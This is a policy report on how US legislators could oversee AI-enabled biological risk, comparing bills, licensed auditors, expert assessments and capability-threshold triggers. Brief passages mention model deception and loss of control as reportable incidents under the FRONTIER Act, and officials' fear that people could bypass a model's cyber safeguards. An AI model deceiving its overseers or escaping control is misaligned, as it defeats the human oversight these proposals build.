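Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward the discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. It would write CAISI into law and have it license independent verification organisations, which are private auditors of AI developers' safety practices. Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

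An aspiring auditor would first send CAISI a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them current. CAISI could grant a licence only if it found every part of the plan adequate for each kind of catastrophic risk in the draft. One such risk is that a model gives help, beyond what is publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Auditors would therefore have to cover this risk, but the draft lets them choose how to test for it. An auditor could run its own biological evaluations or, if CAISI accepted this, mostly check the developer's.

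Auditors would have better access than any American body has now. A developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The developer could impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, but the auditor would have to describe any material limits on access in its report.

The draft also has a fast procedure for new dangers, which would suit biology well. Suppose an auditor approves a company's precautions in March, and in May an updated model is much better at guiding laboratory work. Once the auditor decides that its earlier finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell CAISI, explain whether a catastrophe may be imminent and recommend corrections. The developer then has seven days to respond, with the auditor's signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 21 days of the auditor's warning, the developer has to tell the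 auditor what it has done.

Deciding what counts as adequate is harder. The draft's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings $1 billion in benefits and could contribute to a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If the chance of this is one in a million, the expected harm is $10 million and the model passes, but if the chance is one in a thousand, the expected harm is $10 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of a thousand with much confidence, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. Choosing between those conclusions is arguably a political decision, and under the draft a private firm would initially make it.

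Congress would receive the audit results indirectly, through CAISI. CAISI could recommend legislation based on patterns in the audits, and it would publish periodic summaries. It would also send two committees an annual assessment of new or emerging model capabilities that matter for security. From January 2028, it would report annually on safety incidents and on gaps in its own legal powers. Reporting those gaps is useful because an agency is well placed to notice where its powers fall short.

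Under the draft, both CAISI's new legal basis and developers' duty to publish safety frameworks would expire after three years. The first audits could be up to a year away, which would leave time for only four or five rounds. That is enough to find out whether auditing works, but too few to show much of a trend. When a company gives CAISI information under its general duties, the draft also bars federal and state governments from using that information to regulate the activity concerned. This may make companies more candid, but CAISI could learn of a biological danger through information that regulators can't act on.

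The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026, since revised, also relies on licensed auditors. The table compares the Great American AI Act draft with the executive order and S. 2938.

| | June 2026 executive order | S. 2938 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | Federal agencies | Department of Energy, with outside assessors where feasible | Private auditors licensed by CAISI |
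| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | No, above 10²⁶ operations | No, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Biological risk | Not mentioned | Only as part of "weaponization" | Biological weapons named in the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Who receives results | Agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | Developers get test reports; Congress gets a plan with yearly updates | CAISI; Congress gets summaries and recommendations |
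| Power over release | None | Ban on deployment by developers that do not take part | CAISI can refer breaches to the attorney general, but approving releases is not among its listed duties |

### Power to stop a release

Other proposals would give the government a say in whether a model is released. The strictest is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which a developer could release a model only after approval. Whoever gave the approval would have to see the evidence first, and could block a release by withholding approval.

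The risk of biological misuse is a good reason to require approval before a developer publishes a model's weights. Nobody can recall every copy afterwards, so a test that reveals a danger a month later comes too late. The drawback is that the approving body has to decide how much biological capability is too much, when the evidence for any particular threshold is weak. It would also probably be blamed more for approving a model that caused harm than for delaying one that would have helped to develop a vaccine, which would make it more cautious.

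The SAFE AI Act, which exists so far only as an outline, would let the government stop a model only in an emergency. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published the outline on 19 November 2026. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so that officials could see problems without waiting for a finished model or a written report. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. To use this authority, the government would have to act quickly and be confident in its evidence, and the evaluators inside the company would be best placed to help it do both.

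A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The bill is stricter than Warner's earlier Secure AI Development Act, which combined tests before deployment with voluntary incident reporting, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

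### How the bills stalled

In mid-September 2026 a federal law looked possible, though Trump still opposed regulation and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The next day Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

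The main Senate talks had stopped by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, as saying that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar did not yet have an agreement. Any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

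Later that day Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected. He argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He added that Congress should not legislate hastily and that federal standards had to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. Warner replied that the bill was as pared down as possible and that every senator he had talked to thought Congress needed to move. He promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

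Cruz's reference to state laws concerns preemption, which is in dispute throughout these negotiations. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) describes an executive order Trump signed in late 2025 that targeted states with "cumbersome" AI rules and threatened their grant funding. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But Republicans are divided on preemption, and Semafor reports that opposition within the party defeated an attempt to override state laws in 2025.

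In the House, the Great American AI Act draft would temporarily preempt certain state laws, while the SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum and let states go further. Developers have a fair case for a single national standard, since three slightly different incident rules add cost without providing much more information about biological risk. But preemption could interrupt outside testing. Illinois's yearly audits are due to begin in 2028. If a federal law displaced them, and the legal basis for its own auditors expired after three years while the preemption continued, the country could have no routine outside checks.

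In early December 2026, federal testing of frontier models for biological risk still depended on voluntary agreements. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Auditors by 31 December

While Congress was stuck, the White House arranged a voluntary version of outside auditing. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and six companies agreed on dates for the commitments the companies had made in a September accord with the White House. The companies were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

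By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

This is faster than anything in Congress. If the companies meet the dates, auditors could be working a year before Illinois's requirement begins. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding", and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments mentions biology, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who never looks at biological risk.

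If an auditor's contract includes biological evaluations, access to unreleased models and a report that the government can read, the commitment will do much of what the draft Great American AI Act is meant to do. To check, a congressional committee could ask the six companies for the contract terms in January without passing a law.

### Cost, staff and delay

Opponents of compulsory testing worry about how much it would cost, who would do it and how long it would take. The Great American AI Act draft covers cost in the most detail. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI recover its costs through fees on auditors and large developers. The developers would also pay their auditors. S. 2938 authorises no money, so the Department of Energy would have to find the funds elsewhere or wait for Congress to provide them. A testing programme with broad legal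 powers but no budget would give legislators little reliable information.

Staffing is probably the more serious constraint. If eight developers each released four major models a year and the government had 45 days with each one, it would be testing about four models at any time. With the 90 days in the May draft of the executive order, it would be testing about eight. That workload is manageable, but each test would need people who understand both AI and dangerous pathogens, and preferably hold a security clearance. AI companies want many of the same people and can pay them far more. The House draft would let CAISI hire experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the level of the vice president's salary. CAISI would also have to tell Congress every year where it was short of talent. Licensed auditors are another way around the problem, since private firms can set their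 own pay.

The strongest political objections are about delay. Cruz describes AI development as a race with China, and waiting several weeks before every release could let competitors catch up. It would also delay models that help with medical research. The sponsors reply that companies should not be the only judges of when a model is ready. Maloy argues that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show they have done their homework before wide use. The Democratic senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would regulate themselves when their profits were at stake. Some Republicans also want testing to come first, including Hawley, who wrote in *The Washington Post* in September 2026 that models should go through compulsory national security tests before deployment.

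The length of the window also limits what testers can learn. In 30 or 45 days they can run question sets and have experts probe the model, but they would struggle to recruit for, run and analyse a study that follows novices through weeks of laboratory work. A longer wait would allow better evidence but delay access for everyone who could have used the model safely. Alternatively, testers could do quick tests before release and slower studies afterwards. This works much better for models that stay on a company's own servers, since the company can still restrict them if the later results are bad.

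## Periodic expert assessments for legislators

In a periodic assessment, a group of experts or officials tries to judge the overall biological risk from AI and reports at regular intervals on how it is changing. Testers learn mostly about the model they test, even if they spend a long time with it, but the risk also depends on which biological tools people can download, how much laboratory work machines can do, whether DNA suppliers check their customers, and how quickly a country could contain an outbreak.

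Suppose that in one year a developer releases a slightly better chatbot, a university publishes a free protein design program, and a company lets AI agents place orders with its automated laboratory. Each change might look minor to the people following it. Only someone who looked at all three would ask how far a person could get by combining them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, likewise says that evaluators of any AI system should examine the whole system, including its tools, environment and users, and not just the model.

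The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, already does this on a small scale, publishing "horizon scans" of AI and biology based on expert interviews and public developments. In spring 2026, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reported that protein design tools were improving steadily and that coding agents had made computational biology easier for more people. But automated laboratories could mostly run only specific workflows, and some experts thought AI companies had paused in connecting their chatbots to outside biological tools. AI was therefore advancing faster in computational work than in laboratory work, a gap that still limited what people could do and that chatbot test scores could not have revealed.

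Assessments should also cover defences. Pannu told Congress in December 2025 that AI could help detect outbreaks earlier, design better protective equipment and speed up production of medicines and vaccines. If defences improved faster than attackers' capabilities, overall risk could fall even as every new model scored higher on tests of dangerous knowledge.

The political argument for regular assessments is that a report with a due date gives a committee a reason to hold a hearing even when AI safety is not in the news. Congress's interest tends to follow the news. For example, the Senate talks of September 2026 began during a burst of public alarm and stalled within weeks. But a due date helps only while the requirement lasts. In March 2025, Congress let expire a legal requirement that it receive annual briefings on the National Biodefense Strategy.

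### Three designs from Congress

In July 2023, Senators Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced S. 2399, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*. It would have required the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response to assess whether advances in AI, such as open-source models and large language models, could help someone develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons, intentionally or not.

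The bill, which is about a page long, would have required the assistant secretary to assess the risk and start initiatives to address it. Those initiatives "may include" regular monitoring of catastrophic biological risks and a summary for the National Health Security Strategy, which the department updates every four years. Because these were optional, an official could have obeyed the law without monitoring anything regularly or telling Congress what the assessments found. The bill also gave the office no power to demand information from AI developers. It was introduced but went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary (2023).

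Budd tried again in April 2026 with Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat. Their bill, S. 4363, the *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), would expand the biodefense threat assessment that federal agencies update every two years and report to congressional committees. The next update would have to cover the risks of engineering biology, the use of engineering methods to redesign living cells. The bill never mentions AI, but it covers the misuse of "methods, tools, or information" connected with the field. That would include AI programs that design DNA or proteins, and probably a chatbot's laboratory advice.

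S. 4363 is much more specific than S. 2399 about what Congress should receive. The agencies would have to:

- assess current and expected threats
- describe the government's research on defences
- find gaps, overlaps and ambiguities in existing law
- recommend changes, with detailed proposals for legislation and an estimate of the funding needed

The main document would be unclassified, so any legislator could read it, and the agencies could put secret material in an annex. The agencies would also have to consult outsiders, including life scientists who had received no federal grant or contract for five years, presumably because the sponsors wanted to hear from some people whose funding does not depend on the agencies. According to *Kaine and Budd Introduce Bill to Boost Safety and Security*, from the Office of Senator Kaine, the report would also include an intelligence assessment, which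 no AI company could supply.

The main flaw in S. 4363 is that it requires this analysis only once, so the agencies could leave engineering biology out again two years later. Sponsors could fix this by changing "the first time" to "each time". The bill would also restart the annual biodefense briefings for about five years, but these cover the national strategy as a whole. The Congressional Research Service listed the bill among Congress's options in November 2026. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

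The only recurring assessment of the three that Congress has enacted covers far more than biology. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security must work with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to report to Congress on threats that could set back human civilisation. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, and explain what limited the assessment. The original Senate bill (2022) would have created an interagency committee on the subject, but the enacted text instead requires the secretary and FEMA to coordinate with officials across the government.

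The two agencies turned to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the research organisation RAND runs. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to RAND's summary, the overall risk had been growing in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. The researchers expected the risk from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets to stay constant, so the growth must come from the other four threats, which include AI and pandemics. The report lists AI and pandemics separately, but a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help would belong to both categories.

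The law's timetable makes it almost useless for tracking AI. The first report was due by 23 December 2023 and appeared about ten months late, and the next is not due until December 2033. The law also asks for legislative recommendations only on how to assess the risk, not on how to reduce it. The report goes to the Senate's homeland security and armed services committees and the House's transportation and armed services committees, but not to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair led the Republican side of the 2026 negotiations on AI, or the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which held the hearing where Pannu testified.

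The assessment seems to have led to little action on AI. Two years after it appeared, Congress still had not passed a broad law on AI. RAND shouldn't be blamed for this, since nobody had asked for a plan to regulate AI. The law that mandated the assessment does require federal emergency plans to include a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, but it requires this whatever the assessment finds.

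Congress can also order a report without passing a separate bill. In 2026, House appropriators put a requirement for a State Department report on China's AI into a draft spending bill. Dang reports in *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* that the department would have 180 days from enactment to measure China's progress on independent public benchmarks and compare it with American systems. A similar provision could commission a biological assessment, but to make it recur, Congress would have to renew the provision or include a schedule.

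### One-off studies and continuous tracking

President Biden's 2023 executive order led to two useful studies. One was a 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security on how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department warned that AI could lower barriers for attackers at every skill level, and that weaknesses in existing biological and chemical security rules would add to the danger. The order asked for a report to the president, not to Congress, and did not ask for another.

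The other was *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Its committee concluded that AI tools could not yet design an entirely new virus, partly because suitable data did not exist, and that physically making anything was still a bottleneck. The committee also recommended watching for early signs of change. For instance, if researchers assembled a particular kind of dataset, the government should start looking for the capability that the data might make possible. This recommendation is close to a design for a standing assessment, because someone has to keep checking whether such a dataset has been assembled.

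The third candidate is the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created and whose members include sitting legislators. Its 2025 report was mostly about keeping the United States ahead in biotechnology, but it also dealt with misuse. Pannu told the House subcommittee that the commission had endorsed security controls on the small share of biological data most likely to enable misuse of AI. The commission also recommended a central office in the Department of Energy to manage and store biological data, and by December 2025 Congress was considering a bill based on that recommendation. No other American study described here is linked so directly to a bill, and it probably helped that some of the commissioners could introduce legislation themselves.

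Congress could make any of these assessments regular by giving the body that produced it a schedule and a budget. Pannu's proposal would go further by having CAISI continuously track the benefits and risks of chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robotics together. CAISI would also keep a list of worrying biological capabilities, an idea that came up at a National Academies workshop and is modeled on how officials already classify risky experiments. According to Pannu, CAISI had given biological models and automated laboratories less attention than chatbots.

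If CAISI wrote the assessments, its staff would already have test results from unreleased models. But they would need help from health and intelligence agencies to judge how good the country's defences are and who might want to attack. Pannu did not propose that CAISI report to Congress at set times, but Congress could require it to send each revision of its list, with reasons, to the relevant committees.

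### The two international reports

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for the *International AI Safety Report*. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 people write it. They send drafts to outside experts, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists China among those countries, but not the United States. The writers decide what goes in and make no policy recommendations.

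The 2026 edition has a separate chapter on biological and chemical weapons. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's summary of the chapter, highlights two further findings. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and scientists used AI for the first time to design the whole genome of a significantly modified virus, which infects bacteria, not people.

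The UN panel is newer and broader. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, for terms ending in February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. Euronews (2026) reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China, Russia and America's European allies in favour. Two members are American, but all members serve in a personal capacity. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027. The next report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

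The preliminary report contains little about biology. The panel lists malicious use of biological and chemical technology by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It says studies show that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". This summarizes the evidence fairly but gives legislators almost nothing to act on.

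The panel also can't look at military uses of AI, because the General Assembly excluded them. The panel interprets this exclusion to cover biological misuse in the military domain, so a state weapons programme would be outside its mandate. Some of the activity that Anthropic found at institutions it linked to adversarial states might also be outside the mandate.

Both reports are most useful to countries with no testers of their own. The UN panel points out that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Members of Congress probably benefit most from having a description of the problem that people from rival countries have agreed on. The two reports are not independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, at least two senior advisers to the safety report also sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites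 the safety report repeatedly.

The table compares these mechanisms by the five parts set out at the beginning.

| | Mandate | Access to evidence | Method of judgment | Audience | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2399 | AI and biological or chemical weapons; no set interval | No new powers | Left to the health department | Congress, if the department chooses | Health department initiatives |
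| S. 4363 | Engineering biology, once, in a two-yearly update | Federal agencies' information, including intelligence | Agency analysis after outside consultation | Congressional committees | Agencies propose laws and funding |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | All global catastrophic threats, every ten years | Federal agencies and outside experts | Expert estimates of likelihood and consequences | Four congressional committees | None specific to AI |
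| Homeland Security and National Academies studies | One study each | Government and outside experts | Expert analysis | Mainly the executive branch | None |
| Biotechnology commission | Biotechnology and national security, for a limited period | Government and outside experts | Commissioners' judgment | Congress and the president | None |
| CAISI proposal | Biological AI, reviewed at least every six months | Voluntary chatbot testing, plus new authority over biological models | Benchmarks and evaluations | Developers, researchers and officials | Precautions by developers |
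| *International AI Safety Report* | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI, about yearly | Mostly published research | Synthesis by independent writers | Policymakers worldwide | None |
| UN panel | All non-military AI, yearly | Mostly published research | Broad consensus of 40 members | UN member states | None |
| NTI horizon scans | AI and biology, twice in the first half of 2026 | Interviews and public sources | An expert's synthesis | Anyone | None |

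None of these mechanisms legally requires a government or legislature to answer an assessment by a set date. Another common weakness is limited access to models. Only the CAISI proposal would give assessors regular access to unreleased models, and it depends partly on developers' cooperation. S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, would combine compulsory access with a yearly plan for Congress, but its tests need not cover biology.

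### Reports that age quickly

Expert reports take months to write and review, and AI changes in the meantime. The finding about virology troubleshooting in the *International AI Safety Report* described o3, which came out in April 2025 and was about ten months old when the report appeared. NTI had the same problem on a smaller scale. Teran stopped collecting material at the beginning of April 2026, and by 23 April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, both of which scored higher on biology tests than earlier models.

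A legislator who relied on a two-year-old assessment of what chatbots can do would be badly out of date. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of three to eight between yearly reports and 11 to 64 between reports two years apart. Nobody has shown that biological capabilities follow the same curve, and physical work almost certainly doesn't.

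Assessors usually keep their reports current with interim updates. Teran added a section on the two new models and noted that both companies had put them in equivalent risk tiers, below the tier for expert help with novel weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* team published two short updates in late 2025, between its full editions. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs at any time, but the subjects it has named so far, such as child safety and the environment, do not include biological risk.

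Much of what legislators need to know also changes slowly. A gap in the law remains until someone closes it, and hospitals, disease surveillance and vaccine factories take years to build. A sensible schedule would therefore include a full assessment of laws, defences and physical bottlenecks every two years, and a short update on AI capabilities at least every six months. S. 4363 could provide the full assessment if it made that assessment recurring. NTI's scans suggest that the AI update could be fairly cheap, although a government version would also need people with access to confidential test results.

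### Reports that bind nobody

The complaint that governments can ignore these assessments is harder to answer. RAND's assessment shows how easily a report can satisfy a legal requirement and change very little. Both international reports also avoid recommending policies, so a legislator alarmed by the evidence still has to work out what to do.

Supporters of these reports reply that legislators have to agree on the facts before they can agree on a law. California offers some evidence for this. The state's expert report on frontier AI also had no legal force, but legislators drew on it when they wrote SB 53 a few months after the report's draft appeared. However, the governor had commissioned the report, so people with power to act were already waiting for it. Assessments of climate change and the ozone layer have a much longer record, and a later section examines whether they led to legislation.

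Giving a report legal force could also make it worse. If its conclusions automatically led to new rules, governments would have more reason to fight over its wording and authors. The United States voted against the UN panel even though the panel can't bind anyone, and one with binding power would probably have attracted more opposition. Experts from the United States, China and Russia can at least sign the same document if it makes no recommendations.

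The drawback of that agreement is that someone else has to turn the findings into proposals. The agencies in S. 4363 would be well placed to do this for Congress, since they would have to draft legislation and estimate its cost. The UN panel warns that although more than 40 kinds of AI governance instrument already exist, there is little evidence on how well they work in practice.

Legislators could accept every finding in an assessment and still disagree about whether it called for a new law, unless they had agreed beforehand on what result would be bad enough. Several experts told Teran that the field had produced many ways to measure AI without first deciding how much risk is tolerable.

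## Rules that take effect when a capability threshold is crossed

A trigger is a rule that pairs a threshold (a defined level of capability, computing power or harm) with an action that somebody must take when a model or event crosses it. Without a trigger, an alarming report starts an argument about whether the finding matters, what to do and who should do it. If a legislature sets a trigger in advance, most of that argument happens before anyone knows which company the rule will hurt.

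The White House relied on a trigger in 2023, when it learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a man in a remote Cambodian village and killed his daughter. If the virus had started to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls that the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained human-to-human transmission. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise in cases and decided not to alert the president. The same trigger would have forced a fast response to a real pandemic.

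In June 2026, officials began to fear that people could bypass the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable model, but they had no agreed trigger for intervening. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the government's use of export controls that month unprecedented. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, warns that improvising like this would be far more dangerous in biology, where capabilities are harder to observe and measure.

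Panjabi proposes three warning signs for AI and biology, each with an action:

| Warning sign | Paired action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need expert judgment | Independent evaluators test models before deployment |
| A customer orders an AI-generated "sequence of concern" from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design systems adopt watermarking and tracing tools |
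| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biological work | DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers screen more widely |

The signs are well chosen because each would be evidence that AI is making it easier to go from knowing something to doing it in a laboratory. A model could answer a dangerous question without triggering any of them.

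The actions are less convincing as responses, because independent testing and tracing tools would mostly help the government notice the signs. If an evaluator found that novices could now solve problems they couldn't solve a year earlier, testing would already be under way, and officials would still have to decide what to do next. Wider screening is closer to a response, but it would be worth having before the sign appeared. The H5N1 trigger was stronger because officials knew what they would do once it went off. A law based on Panjabi's list would need to add responses planned in advance, such as limiting a model's biological features to verified users within a week.

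### If-then commitments

AI companies adopted rules triggered by a model's capabilities before any legislature did. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach. If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, its developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. One example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People can agree on what the developer of such a model should do even if they disagree about when, or whether, it will arrive.

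Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, with safety levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below them.

Threshold rules had their first big tests in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological and similar weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added automated filters to block a narrow range of weapons-related help and tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent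 as having "High" biological and chemical capability and switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies therefore added safeguards because they could not show that a model was safe enough, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. This is the most useful lesson for legislators, because proof about biological risk is slow and expensive to get. The companies had also chosen the safeguards beforehand, so neither had to start designing them after the worrying result. But both still released their products.

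Those thresholds are less informative now, because both companies had placed their newest models above them by April 2026. The next threshold in each framework is the one for novel weapons, and a model could become much more helpful to a trained biologist without crossing it.

A company can also change its own triggers. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on. That may be true, and it is a good argument for putting the trigger in a law that binds competitors too. In September, the advocacy group ARI joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in urging the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set mandatory safety standards (ARI, 2026). Panjabi similarly criticises the White House's voluntary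 accord with AI companies for largely leaving them to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

### Writing a trigger into law

A legal trigger can take four main forms. Congress can write a duty into a statute, let an agency set it by rule, let an official issue an emergency order, or let an agency propose a rule that takes effect only if Congress approves it. These forms differ mainly in who can put the duty into effect and how hard the trigger is to change.

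A duty written into a statute takes effect without any further decision by government. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe that one has happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of its four kinds of incident need not involve harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This improves on California's law, but the bill still doesn't list test results that show dangerous biological capability. Congress would have to add them to make developers report them within 72 hours.

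An agency rule is easier to update than a statute. The *FRONTIER Act* would let an under secretary of commerce raise, but not lower, the levels of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law, with a review at least every two years. Allowing only increases makes sense if the worry is that cheaper computing will gradually bring harmless companies under the law, but it makes less sense for biology, because no rule under this power could bring in a small but hazardous model.

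The bill would have each large developer identify its own risk thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for company safety frameworks and could perhaps use them to insist on a particular biological threshold, though the bill does not require this. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes that federal agencies and the national laboratories define AI hazard levels within six months and attach required safeguards to each, much as the Department of Energy already does for nuclear facilities. A graded scale would suit biology better than a single threshold, since SecureBio expects dangerous capability to emerge along a spectrum.

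Emergency orders are the fastest kind of rule. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover all use of the model or only certain users, purposes or means of access, so the secretary could shut off advanced biological help for unverified users and leave the rest of a chatbot running. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and, unless the secretary chose otherwise, to later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

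Other emergency proposals are vaguer. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and California's November 2026 recommendations include a power to order an immediate shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* observes that phrases like these require judgment rather than measurement. Whoever held the power would have to decide under pressure what evidence was enough.

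### When Congress has to approve the change

S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill, uses the form that needs approval by Congress. A new definition to replace its limit of 10²⁶ operations would take effect like this:

1. The secretary of energy proposes the new definition in a rule.
2. The secretary submits the rule to Congress.
3. The House and Senate both pass a joint resolution approving it.
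4. The president signs the resolution, or two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.
5. The new definition replaces the old one.

The Constitution limits how Congress can overrule an agency. Congress used to write laws that let one or both chambers cancel an agency's decision by a simple vote, known as a legislative veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down one such veto, which the House had used to reverse a decision to let a man stay in the United States. The Court held that an action with legislative effect must pass both chambers and go to the president. Congress therefore can't give a committee the power to cancel an agency's new biological threshold on its own.

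Drafters who want Congress to keep control have two main options. They can let a rule take effect unless Congress enacts a law blocking it, which is how the Congressional Review Act of 1996 treats most major rules. Or they can keep the rule from taking effect until Congress enacts a law approving it, as S. 2938 does. If Congress does nothing, as is usual, the new threshold replaces the old one only under the first option.

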